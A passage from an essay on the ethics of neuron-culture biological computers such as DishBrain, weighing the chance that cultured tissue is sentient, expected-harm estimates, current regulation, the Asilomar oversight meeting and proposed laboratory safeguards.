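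A simple calculation shows why the probability should make a difference. A measure is worth taking if

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that a culture can suffer, *H* is the suffering the measure would prevent if it can, and *C* is the cost of the measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that *p* is 0.1% and *H* is 10,000 units, so the measure prevents 10 units of suffering on average. Replacing the random pulses after a miss with gentler feedback might cost 1 unit, which is worth paying. A ban might cost 5,000 units, and would be worth it only if *p* were above 50%.

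This calculation partly answers Żuradzki, who asks why a very slight chance of under-attribution should lead us to forbid research. For simplicity, he compares only permitting research with banning it, and leaves out limiting it. Jackson points out that a moderate version of the principle would try to reduce possible suffering without insisting on eliminating it. But the calculation also supports Żuradzki's main point, because it counts lost benefits as a harm.

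### What the bar would demand for a flat culture

| Theory | What it treats as sufficient | Does a flat cortical culture have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Merker's midbrain theory | An upper brainstem that combines needs, targets and actions | No |
| Theories based on loops between cortex and thalamus | Working loops in a waking brain | No |
| Global workspace theory | Broadcasting to many specialised systems | No |
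| Recurrent processing theory | Signals that return from later sensory areas to earlier ones | It has loops between cells, but no such areas |
| Integrated information theory | Integrated information, in any material | Probably |

On the first three theories, Birch and Browning's rule requires nothing for DishBrain. On the fourth, the answer depends on what "sufficient" means. Kreitmair's *Consciousness and the Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Research* cites the philosopher David Chalmers's definition of a neural correlate of consciousness, in which a brain state is sufficient for a conscious state only under certain conditions. Those conditions might include a working brainstem and a blood supply. Isolated cortex will rarely qualify if the rule requires tissue to meet them too, but otherwise a well-organised patch of visual cortex in a dish might.

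Birch notes in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* that, under the full version of integrated information theory, kidney, heart and gut organoids, or parts of them, would have some form of experience. If that theory counts as serious and credible, almost every living tissue in a laboratory meets the low bar, as do many things that are not alive, so the bar does not help us decide what to protect first.

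### Sentience candidates and investigation priorities

Birch's later work narrows the range of theories that count. He thinks scientists who disagree about sentience can still agree on which positions are reasonable. At the strict end of his range, sentience requires brain mechanisms found only in primates. At the generous end, it requires only a midbrain or something that does a similar job, such as the central complex of an insect. He excludes stricter views, such as the view that sentience requires language, and more generous ones, such as the view that a spinal cord is sentient by itself. He argues that there are so many improbable theories, with such different practical implications, that admitting them all would derail any discussion.

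Birch finds integrated information theory hard to place in this range. He judges a theory by how far evidence supports it, rather than by how many followers it has, and he considers the metaphysics behind the full version of integrated information theory highly speculative. Critics can still dispute where he draws the line, since he includes Merker's theory, which has far fewer followers and, by his own account, only weak evidence.

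His definition of a sentience candidate requires both a realistic possibility of sentience and evidence "rich enough" for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. Integrated information theory does badly on the second requirement because it has no account of valence yet. Someone who accepted the theory and believed that DishBrain had experiences would not know whether to give it more stimulation or less.

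A system that falls short of this standard may still be an investigation priority. Birch uses this term when researchers could plausibly find enough evidence to make the system a sentience candidate, and when human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions. He counts adult insects as sentience candidates, and insect larvae, spiders and nematode worms as investigation priorities. He proposes asking which category a system belongs to instead of whether it is sentient.

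By these definitions, a flat culture seems to be an investigation priority at most. It has far more neurons than a nematode worm, but the worm has an evolved nervous system that runs a body, and researchers can study how its behaviour changes with its needs. The case is stronger for an assembloid containing brainstem tissue, because tests could show that it meets Birch's brainstem rule. Classing a system as an investigation priority is a reason to study it, but not to assume in the meantime that it suffers.

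### The reply from DishBrain's makers

In 2022 Tsutomu Sawai and colleagues proposed a precautionary approach to organoids that might be conscious. Kagan, Duc and colleagues replied in *Neurons Embodied in a Virtual World* (2022) that precaution does not justify restrictions when there is no evidence of consciousness. Two of the four authors disclosed that they worked for Cortical Labs.

Kagan and colleagues are right that failing to disprove consciousness is not evidence for it. But nobody can currently supply the clear evidence they ask for. They reject the perturbational complexity index as a test for cultures, pointing out that disturbing an ants' nest can also produce a more complex pattern of activity. If no available test can detect consciousness in a dish, we learn little from the lack of a positive result. Jackson adds that if ignorance were a reason to treat organoids as non-sentient,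 researchers would have an incentive not to learn more. Kagan and colleagues call for better tests, but until these exist, evidence about structure is the most useful kind available.

Wood and colleagues shift the burden of proof to sceptics, challenging them to explain why consciousness would fail to appear as organoids mature when so many other features of the developing brain do. Their argument relies on organoids following the brain's own programme of development, and they limit it to organoids with several brain regions. DishBrain is a flat culture that is not developing into anything like a brain, so even if they are right, their argument gives no reason to presume that it is or will become conscious.

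Kagan and colleagues also stress the downsides of restrictions. Jackson gives an example of research that could help patients. Researchers infected a brain organoid with the Zika virus, which can cause babies to be born with very small brains, and found that the virus killed some of the cells that produce neurons, an effect they had not seen in mice. Within two years they had identified a drug that they said would stop an infected woman from passing the virus to her baby.

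Kagan and colleagues argue that restricting organoids could also harm animals by prolonging experiments on rodents and primates, which are far more complex than organoids. Birch likewise warns against being so cautious about organoids that they can't replace animals. But he observes that the number of animals used in research rose drastically over the fifty years in which "replace, reduce and refine" became a standard maxim. Having an alternative does not guarantee that laboratories will use fewer animals.

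Birch and Browning reply that the argument about lost medical benefits would also apply to any regulation of animal experiments, and most people find it unpersuasive there. They add that regulation need not stop research. That is a good answer to the claim that there should be no rules, but reviews still take time and money. If organoid studies faced much heavier requirements than mouse studies, some laboratories would have a reason to keep using mice.

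The argument that cultures can replace animals in experiments also depends on what a culture is used for. Testing a painkiller on a culture may spare an animal, but using one to play Doom does not, because the alternative is an ordinary computer. Producing DishBrain's mouse cultures itself required animal embryos.

Kagan and colleagues compare flat cultures with hydrozoans, simple relatives of jellyfish, and the most complex organoids with arthropods, which include insects and crabs. They note that most countries give arthropods little or no protection. But Birch regards adult insects and many crustaceans as sentience candidates, so the second comparison could equally be a reason to protect both arthropods and complex organoids. The comparison with hydrozoans is more reassuring about DishBrain, which is a flat culture, because few people have proposed that hydrozoans are conscious.

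### Putting numbers on the risk

Expected harm is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. For neuron cultures, a rough formula is

expected suffering = culture-hours × chance of sentience × capacity to suffer

Suppose a laboratory runs 30 devices all day, with one culture in each, which gives 30 × 24 = 720 culture-hours. Suppose also that each culture has a 0.1% chance of being sentient and, if it is, 1% of a mouse's capacity to suffer. Both percentages are invented. The expected suffering is then 720 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.0072 mouse-hours a day, or about 26 seconds of a mouse suffering as much as it can.

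A million devices would give 240 mouse-hours a day, equivalent to ten mice suffering around the clock. On the same guesses, the 140 units reported to be running in Melbourne and Singapore would give about two mouse-minutes a day.

| Devices | Chance of sentience | Capacity to suffer, compared with a mouse | Expected mouse-hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.0072 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 1% | 240 |
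| 30 | 10% | 100% | 72 |
| 1 million | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.024 |

In the last two rows, expected suffering is 3,000 times as high for 30 devices as for a million devices, only because the guesses differ. The calculation therefore cannot show whether biological computers are a serious moral problem, but it does show which figures matter, and that a risk too small to worry about in one laboratory could become important if the industry grew.

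The formula also assumes that a sentient culture would suffer constantly. If it suffered only during the random pulses, which take up a little under a quarter of an average Pong session, the result would fall from 240 mouse-hours to about 55. A sentient culture might also find its stimulation pleasant or neutral. The chance that it suffers is therefore lower than the chance that it is sentient, but nobody knows by how much.

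Cultures of the same design are likely to be alike, so either nearly all of them are sentient or nearly none are. A million devices would then have a 99.9% chance of causing no suffering and a 0.1% chance of causing 240,000 mouse-hours of it a day, equivalent to 10,000 mice suffering continuously. Anyone who gives extra weight to avoiding disasters will worry about this more than about 240 mouse-hours a day that are sure to happen, even though the average is the same.

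On the same figures, the laboratory with 30 devices would cause 0.216 expected mouse-hours of suffering over 30 days, or about 13 minutes. If its work spared one mouse 15 minutes of equally intense suffering each month, it would reduce expected suffering overall. On these guesses, replacing even a few painful animal experiments would easily justify the cultures.

### The objection to tiny probabilities

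Multiplying harms by probabilities can lead to absurd conclusions. In a 2009 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an unarmed mugger who asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however low he sets the probability, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Someone could similarly argue that enough cultures would outweigh any human interest, however unlikely they are to feel anything.

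One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. In 1777 the naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, suggested treating anything less likely than one in 10,000 as impossible for practical purposes. In 2023 the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long assumed that a one-in-a-thousand chance of consciousness was enough for a being to deserve some moral consideration. The invented figure of 0.1% just meets their threshold and is ten times Buffon's, but a slightly lower guess would fall below theirs and still be above his. It is hard to see why whether a being deserves moral consideration should depend on such a small difference.

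People sensibly act on some very small risks, but the chance that a neuron culture suffers is harder to estimate than many of these. Aircraft designers try to keep the chance of each kind of catastrophic failure below about one in a billion per hour of flight, and they can estimate that chance by testing parts and studying the records of earlier flights. For a culture, someone may put the chance of suffering at 0.1% only because zero sounds overconfident. They could as easily have chosen 0.001%, which would make the expected harm a hundred times smaller.

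Birch counts only theories that have evidence behind them, which is a more reasonable defence against Pascal's mugging than a numerical threshold. Under this rule, large stakes can't make up for a lack of evidence. The rule doesn't produce a reliable probability, but anyone who claims a risk must say which theory implies it and what supports that theory.

### Whether protection should follow the degree of consciousness

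The figure of 1% of a mouse's capacity to suffer is even harder to justify than the chance of sentience. Researchers might hope for what Kreitmair calls a "neat picture", in which a measurement such as the perturbational complexity index gives a culture's level of consciousness, that level determines its moral status, and its moral status determines how it should be protected.

She rejects its first step because she thinks a system either has an experience or does not. She quotes Tim Bayne and colleagues' observation that a sighted person may be conscious of more things than a blind person but is not more conscious. Experiences differ in their content, such as how many senses they involve, whether they include a sense of self, and whether they feel good or bad.

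Kreitmair thinks moral status depends on what a creature can experience. She imagines one creature that can experience only light or dark and another that can have a thousand different experiences. Both are fully conscious, but she thinks the death of the second would be the greater loss. A single number such as the complexity index cannot describe what an experience is like, and she doubts that other brain measures could do so in enough detail. She concludes that we cannot work out from an organoid's consciousness how much protection to give it, and that society must instead decide how much risk of misjudging its moral status to tolerate.

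Her argument against using a scale to decide protection is convincing, but the number of experiences a creature can have is a poor guide to suffering. A creature that could feel only agony or nothing would have a stronger claim not to be hurt than one that could see a thousand colours and never minded any of them. Kreitmair doubts that valence (how good or bad an experience feels) should matter this much, because an unpleasant state may matter less if the creature has no sense of time passing. But a person whose memory lasted only a second could still be in agony during that second.

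Even if consciousness has no degrees, pain can vary in intensity and duration. Takuya Niikawa and colleagues give these differences more weight. Their framework, described in Neuroscience News' *The Ethics of Research on Conscious Artificial Brains*, bases the strictness of conditions for experiments on the valence and sophistication of an organoid's experiences. Applying it to a culture would require knowledge of those experiences that nobody has.

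### Whether human cells deserve more concern

Some people would worry more about a culture of human neurons than about an otherwise identical culture of mouse neurons. Lavazza (2020) argues in *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness* that an organoid with some form of awareness would deserve special consideration both for its experiences and for its human origin. He extends Kant's principle that we should treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means, and concludes that researchers should probably not use human organoids to study how consciousness arises.

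Porsdam Mann and colleagues distinguish views that base moral status on present capacities, such as sentience, from views that base it on species membership or on the potential to become a person. On the first kind of view, human origin adds nothing by itself. Potential adds little, because even an organoid has far less potential than an embryo to become a person, and a flat culture has none. Species membership may not apply either, because a layer of human cells is not obviously a member of the human species, given that a sample of human blood isn't one.

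Kreitmair's discussion of other organoids supports this. Researchers also grow miniature human livers, kidneys and prostates, and the ethical debate about them is mostly about whether the cell donors consented. If human origin were enough for moral status, these organoids should have it too. Most people's extra concern about brain organoids therefore seems to be about what a brain can do. Donors may still have a legitimate interest in how companies use their cells, but that interest is the donor's, not the culture's.

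Human origin could matter indirectly if human neurons were more likely to support experience, but Kagan and colleagues know of no strong evidence that they are. In an organoid, human genes might eventually produce a more elaborate structure than mouse genes would, but a flat culture has no such structure whichever species its cells come from. Lavazza has suggested studying consciousness in organoids from other primates instead, but recognises that these might also feel pain, so changing the species would not remove the concern about suffering.

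### How missing structures should change the odds

The parts a culture lacks are relevant to all these decisions, but their absence doesn't weaken every argument for sentience equally. *Neural Organoids* distinguishes arguments from similarity to animals known to be sentient, from theories of consciousness, and from basic philosophical commitments. The lack of nociceptors weakens the first, and the lack of specialised regions weakens the second. Neither affects the third if the commitment is that all matter has some kind of experience.

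To see how this affects the total probability, suppose someone divides their confidence among four groups of theories and estimates how likely a flat culture is to be sentient if each group is right. All the figures are invented.

| Group of theories | Confidence in the group | Chance of sentience if the group is right | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling needs a midbrain | 40% | 0.001% | 0.0004% |
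| Feeling needs cortex–thalamus loops or a global workspace | 50% | 0.001% | 0.0005% |
| A local cortical network may be enough | 9% | 0.5% | 0.045% |
| Almost any integrated system may be enough | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |

The total is about 0.1%, the figure in the earlier example. Nearly all of it comes from the last two groups, in which this person has only 10% confidence. If adding a working midbrain raised the chance of sentience in the first row to 50%, the total would rise to about 20%. For this person, the lack of a midbrain is therefore very strong evidence against sentience, although it does not reduce the probability to zero.

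Someone who has already accounted for the missing midbrain, loops and workspace would barely lower the total probability by adding other missing parts, such as the amygdala and adrenal glands. The remaining 0.1% comes almost entirely from theories on which none of these parts is necessary. To reduce it, researchers would need evidence against those theories, or evidence that a flat culture lacks what the theories require.

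The low figure also applies only to a particular design. A company that adds thalamic or brainstem tissue to its cultures can no longer rely on an estimate that assumed they had none, even if the new device runs the same software and plays the same game.

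## Safeguards and rules for laboratories and companies

The rules that currently apply to biological computers protect the people who donated the cells and any live animals used in the research, but not the tissue itself. Several groups have proposed safeguards for the tissue, but some would be hard to apply because nobody knows what is good or bad for a culture.

### The rules that apply now

In Britain, anyone who experiments on a "protected animal" needs a licence from the Home Office. The term covers living vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses, so a dish of neurons does not count. DishBrain's makers worked in Australia, and Milford and colleagues note that the DishBrain paper's short ethics statement cites the Australian code for research animals and the national statement on research with humans. The animal code covers the pregnant mice that supplied the embryos, but not neurons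 on a chip. A company that grows human cells and never uses a live animal does not need an animal licence.

Human tissue rules mainly concern consent. Britain's Human Tissue Act 2004 requires researchers to obtain consent before they remove tissue from a living person, but Jackson explains that it excludes cell lines and cells that have divided in culture. The Act does not require an ethics committee to approve research on cell lines. The Health Research Authority (2026), which oversees research ethics review in England, says that organoid research is within its remit only if it involves people or their tissue. In 2020 Koplin and Savulescu found a similar gap in Australia and the United States, where the rules protected donors but set no limits for the organoid's own sake. In The Scientist's *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation* (2025), the bioethicist Henry Greely says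 that the United States has one kind of committee for research on humans and another for research on animals, but organoids are "neither".

Many universities, funders and journals follow the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research. The 2021 edition, as Jackson quotes it, exempts brain organoids from specialised review because there was no biological evidence of consciousness or pain. Insoo Hyun, who helped to write it, told NPR, in a report republished by KIOS, that his group had "a let's wait and see attitude" and that the technology then advanced rather quickly. The society revised the guidelines in 2025, but the changes concerned embryo models. The Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (September 2026) says the current guidelines require only that researchers report organoid work, however complex the organoid.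 This differs slightly from Jackson's account, but under either description the guidelines don't require anyone to assess the tissue's welfare.

| Rule | Does it protect the tissue itself? | Does it bind a company that sells or rents devices? |
|---|---|---|
| Animal research law | No, only live animals | Only if the company uses live animals |
| Human tissue and consent rules | No, only donors | Mainly when it collects cells from people |
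| Stem cell society's guidelines | No | Only if a funder, journal or partner insists on them |

In May 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, published a report also called *Neural Organoids*. Jackson chaired its working group, which concluded that new legislation would be premature because organoids lack the complexity that might indicate sentience. The group recommended guidance for public and private research, including a list of features that may indicate sentience. It also wants companies and universities to keep a log of every organoid project. In July, researchers, funders and professional bodies agreed to write the guidance together, according to the British Neuroscience Association (2026). The guidance will be advisory, so a company could decline to follow it.

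Tissue banks may have more power over companies than advisory guidance does. Jackson describes a European stem cell bank whose users must sign an agreement on what they may do with the cells. A bank could use such an agreement to forbid growing brainstem tissue for a commercial device, though a company could avoid the restriction by recruiting its own donors.

### The Asilomar meeting

On 6 November 2025 the journal *Science* published *The need for a global effort to attend to human neural organoid and assembloid research*, by Sergiu Pașca, Greely and 15 co-authors. They called for a continuing international process to collect information about the field, encourage discussion and offer guidance when needed. According to Stanford's *Building a framework for oversight of neural organoid and assembloid research*, Pașca and Greely brought together more than 70 people four days later at Asilomar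 in California, where scientists had met in 1975 to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering.

Seven working groups at the meeting sketched an oversight system. Most preferred guidance to binding regulation, and wanted a body that could follow new research, advise local committees and respond quickly. One group pointed out that nobody knows how much organoid research there is, because there is no central record. To protect the tissue, participants proposed comparing organoids with animals whose capacities are better known and watching for signs such as sustained rhythms. They also wanted to define "review triggers", combinations of size, complexity and function that would require an ethical review.

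They did not decide what the triggers should be, whether to create a new organisation, who would pay for it or how to make anyone comply. The Asilomar Conference report recommends spending two to three years on a first draft of guidelines. Its topics for the draft include transplants into animals, donor consent and possible misuse, but not the welfare of tissue in a dish, which it leaves mostly to academic discussion alongside the drafting. This is understandable given the uncertainty, but the first guidelines could then appear without any trigger for reviewing the tissue's welfare.

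Flat cultures could also fall outside the new system. The report defines neural organoids as self-organising three-dimensional structures, which describes FinalSpark's organoids but not the flat cultures in Cortical Labs' devices. Flat cultures are less likely than complex organoids to feel anything, so omitting them may not matter much for welfare at present. But a central record without them would miss much of the industry, and would not show when a company moved from flat cultures to something more complex.

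Participants also discussed what to tell donors. Some people who would give cells for medical research might object to their use in a computer, perhaps because they dislike the idea of a human-machine hybrid. Participants did not agree on how specific consent should be. Some of DishBrain's human cells came from newborn boys, so a parent or guardian would have had to decide for them.

### What Cortical Labs has said and done

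Cortical Labs' staff have written about ethics several times. The broadest paper, *The technology, opportunities, and challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2023), reviews possible uses of devices like DishBrain and the ethical questions they raise. Brett Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer, wrote it with ethicists including Julian Savulescu and Tsutomu Sawai, whose precautionary approach he had criticised in 2022. Kagan also contributed to *Ethics and regulation of human brain organoid research* (Ishida and colleagues, 2025), which contains recommendations from an Asia Pacific working group.

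Cortical Labs deserves credit for working with critics, but a journal article does not commit a company to anything. The company has also been less careful elsewhere. In a 2021 post quoted by Milford and colleagues, it announced "an entirely new mode of being" and admitted that "we don't know what we're making", and four years later it was selling the CL1.

Kagan thinks consciousness in these systems is very unlikely. If it did appear, he said, people would have to decide whether it was right to test on them, given that people already test on animals and eat them. This is a fair point about consistency, but it also supports regulation. In Britain, a scientist who wants to experiment on a mouse must justify the harm and try to reduce it, while a customer who rents a culture to play a game has no such legal duty. Kagan also didn't say what finding, if any, would make the company stop selling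 its devices.

Cortical Labs could make more specific promises without waiting for a law. For example, it could publish which types of tissue its devices contain and agree to an outside review before adding another brain region. Both would be easy to keep as long as it sells only flat cortical cultures.

### What each safeguard would do and cost

**Limits on cells and time.** Milford and colleagues want limits on the number and type of neurons, on what researchers use them for and on how long experiments last, but they do not propose figures. A limit on numbers would be easy to enforce, but it could restrict the wrong devices. A cap of one million cells would ban a flat chip with two million cortical neurons but allow a 900,000-cell assembloid that included midbrain tissue. A limit on cell types would be more useful, because on most theories of feeling, the type of tissue in a culture matters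 more than its size.

Time limits have a similar problem. The neurons in a CL1 live for up to six months, so a customer who runs the device all year needs at least two batches. With a three-month limit, the customer would need four, and the total culture-hours would stay the same. The limit would reduce the risk only if older tissue were more likely to feel something. That is plausible for organoids, which continue to mature, but there is less reason to expect it of flat cultures. Jackson suggests a limit based on either time or development, like the British rule against growing human embryos beyond 14 days. A developmental limit would suit organoids better, because organoids of the same age can differ in maturity.

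**Conditions on research with tissue that might be conscious.** Koplin and Savulescu would allow such research only under six conditions:

- The benefits outweigh the expected harms, including harms to the organoids.
- Non-conscious material could not serve the same purpose.
- Researchers use as few organoids as possible.
- The organoids have no more capacity to suffer than the work requires.
- The researchers design the work to minimise suffering.
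- The organoids do not suffer severely for a long time, unless the purpose is critically important.

The second condition would rule out most uses in computing, because ordinary computers can do tasks such as playing Doom. A study of a serious brain disease might pass. The conditions impose almost no burden until tissue is plausibly conscious, but they work only if researchers recognise that point. Koplin and Savulescu's marker, a resemblance to a 20-week fetal brain, might come too late for an assembloid, which could have a working brainstem long before the rest of it reached that stage.

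Jackson points out another difficulty with replacement. Laboratories are meant to replace animals with organoids where they can. If they also had to replace possibly sentient organoids, the obvious substitute might be an animal.

**Review when a laboratory adds certain structures.** Birch's brainstem rule could be used to decide when a laboratory needs a review. The laboratory would have to consult a committee before growing brainstem tissue, or as soon as it found that some had grown by accident. The presence of the tissue should be enough to require a review, because the organoid might already be sentient by the time tests showed that its brainstem was working. This would add little work at present, since few laboratories grow such tissue and flat cortical cultures would need no review. However, the rule would miss some important changes if feeling depends on the cortex, as some theories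 hold, so adding working connections between the cortex and thalamus should probably require a review too.

Birch has suggested that the British committee that advises on animal research also review organoid research, since it could then compare the harms of using animals with those of using organoids. Jackson sees the appeal but leans towards a new specialist committee, partly because the animal system relies on vets and no profession has equivalent expertise in organoids.

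**Monitoring activity.** Biological computers already record their neurons' spikes, so laboratories would only need to store the records. If each of a CL1's 59 electrodes detected five spikes a second, and the time and place of each spike took eight bytes to store, a day's record would take up about 200 megabytes, a small fraction of an ordinary hard drive. Deciding what to look for would be harder. One sign suggested at Asilomar is "responsive behavior to stimuli", but DishBrain already responded to stimuli, and so does a severed spinal cord. The records might be most useful later, if researchers found a better sign and wanted to check whether older cultures had shown it.

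To avoid feedback that might feel bad, a company could stop sending cultures random pulses after mistakes. DishBrain's cultures learned less when silence replaced the pulses, but worse play matters little in a game. A harder problem is that silence raised the entropy of their firing more than the pulses did, so anyone who thinks disorder in the network feels bad might conclude that silence was worse. Reservoir designs avoid this choice because they don't need to give the cells feedback, although the cells still receive the pulses that carry the input.

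**Limits on sales before the industry grows.** Some advocates propose a worldwide moratorium on the widespread sale of devices like the CL1, while leaving open whether research should continue. They compare the industry to factory farming, which became very hard to restrict once many businesses and customers depended on it. Less careful companies could also undercut those that refuse to use tissue that might suffer. These are good reasons to make rules early, but weaker reasons to stop selling flat cultures, which are very unlikely to feel anything. A moratorium would also stop customers from using flat cultures to test drugs. Requiring a licence to sell devices that contain brainstem tissue would set a similar precedent with much less disruption, since no company is known to sell such devices.

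### Three devices

The safeguards differ most clearly when we apply them to particular devices. The last device in the table is hypothetical, because the Stanford pain assembloid had no brainstem organoid and the Johns Hopkins assembloid was not built around a pain pathway.

| Safeguard | Flat culture playing a game | Cortical organoid used as a computer | Assembloid with a brainstem and pain pathway |
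|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of one million cells | Allows most | Allows small ones | Allows it if it is small enough |
| Koplin and Savulescu's conditions | Not triggered | Not triggered until it resembles a 20-week fetal brain | Might be triggered too late |
| Review of brainstem tissue | Not triggered | Triggered only if the tissue appears by accident | Triggered before anyone grows it |
| Activity records | Cheap but hard to interpret | Could show changes as it matures | Could help to show whether the brainstem works |
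| Avoiding bad feedback | Unclear what to avoid | Unclear what to avoid | Avoid activating the pain-sensing cells |
| Moratorium on sales | Stops sales | Stops sales | Little effect while only researchers grow it |

For a flat culture, it seems enough to keep records and avoid random pulses when the experiment works equally well without them. A long review of every new game would take committee time away from riskier tissue.

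A cortical organoid needs more attention because it can change after a customer starts using it. Its owner should check periodically for unintended cell types, since brainstem tissue has grown by accident before. A company that keeps an organoid for years should also review it again at set ages, because the original assessment covered much less mature tissue.

Of the three, only the assembloid should need approval before anyone makes it. Using it as a computer would be hard to justify, since computing doesn't require pain-sensing cells. A laboratory studying pain might have a better case, but it should first consider whether it needs the brainstem and the pain pathway in the same tissue. If it could study them in separate assembloids, neither would contain the combination that causes the most concern.

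### When nobody knows what would help

Animal welfare rules assume that people can roughly tell what hurts an animal and what it needs. British law regulates a procedure if it may cause at least as much pain or distress as the skilled insertion of a hypodermic needle. There is no comparable threshold for cultured neurons. Jackson asks what the basic needs of a sentient organoid would be, and whether they would depend on which part of the brain it resembled. A rule that a laboratory must stop at the first sign of distress would not protect a culture if nobody knew how to recognise its distress.

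Koplin and Savulescu suggest giving an anaesthetic before an experiment that might cause pain. This could work for a brief procedure, such as cutting an organoid in half. It would be little use for a biological computer, because a dose strong enough to prevent experience would probably also suppress the activity the computer relies on. They also suggest editing genes so that organoids cannot feel pain. In an assembloid with pain-sensing cells, researchers could disable the NaV1.7 channel, since doing so stopped the Stanford tissue from firing in synchrony. A cortical culture has no pain-sensing cells to edit, and nobody knows which gene to edit to prevent other unpleasant states.

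Koplin and Savulescu also recommend stimulating surroundings, and perhaps companionship, for organoids that develop advanced mental abilities. A laboratory could try this by sending a culture more varied pulses, but if unpredictability felt bad to the culture, the added variety would make its experience worse.

Other safeguards don't require this knowledge. Using fewer cultures, simpler tissue or shorter experiments reduces the amount of possible suffering, whatever form it might take. These measures would also reduce any pleasant experience, but a culture that is never made is not deprived of anything. This makes them safer than trying to make a culture comfortable.

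Even in the assembloid, where researchers know which cells carry the pain signal, a painkiller might not be enough. A drug that blocked those cells would suppress activity in the pain pathway, but the brainstem tissue could still produce fear or distress by itself, and researchers might conclude from the lack of pain signals that nothing was wrong.
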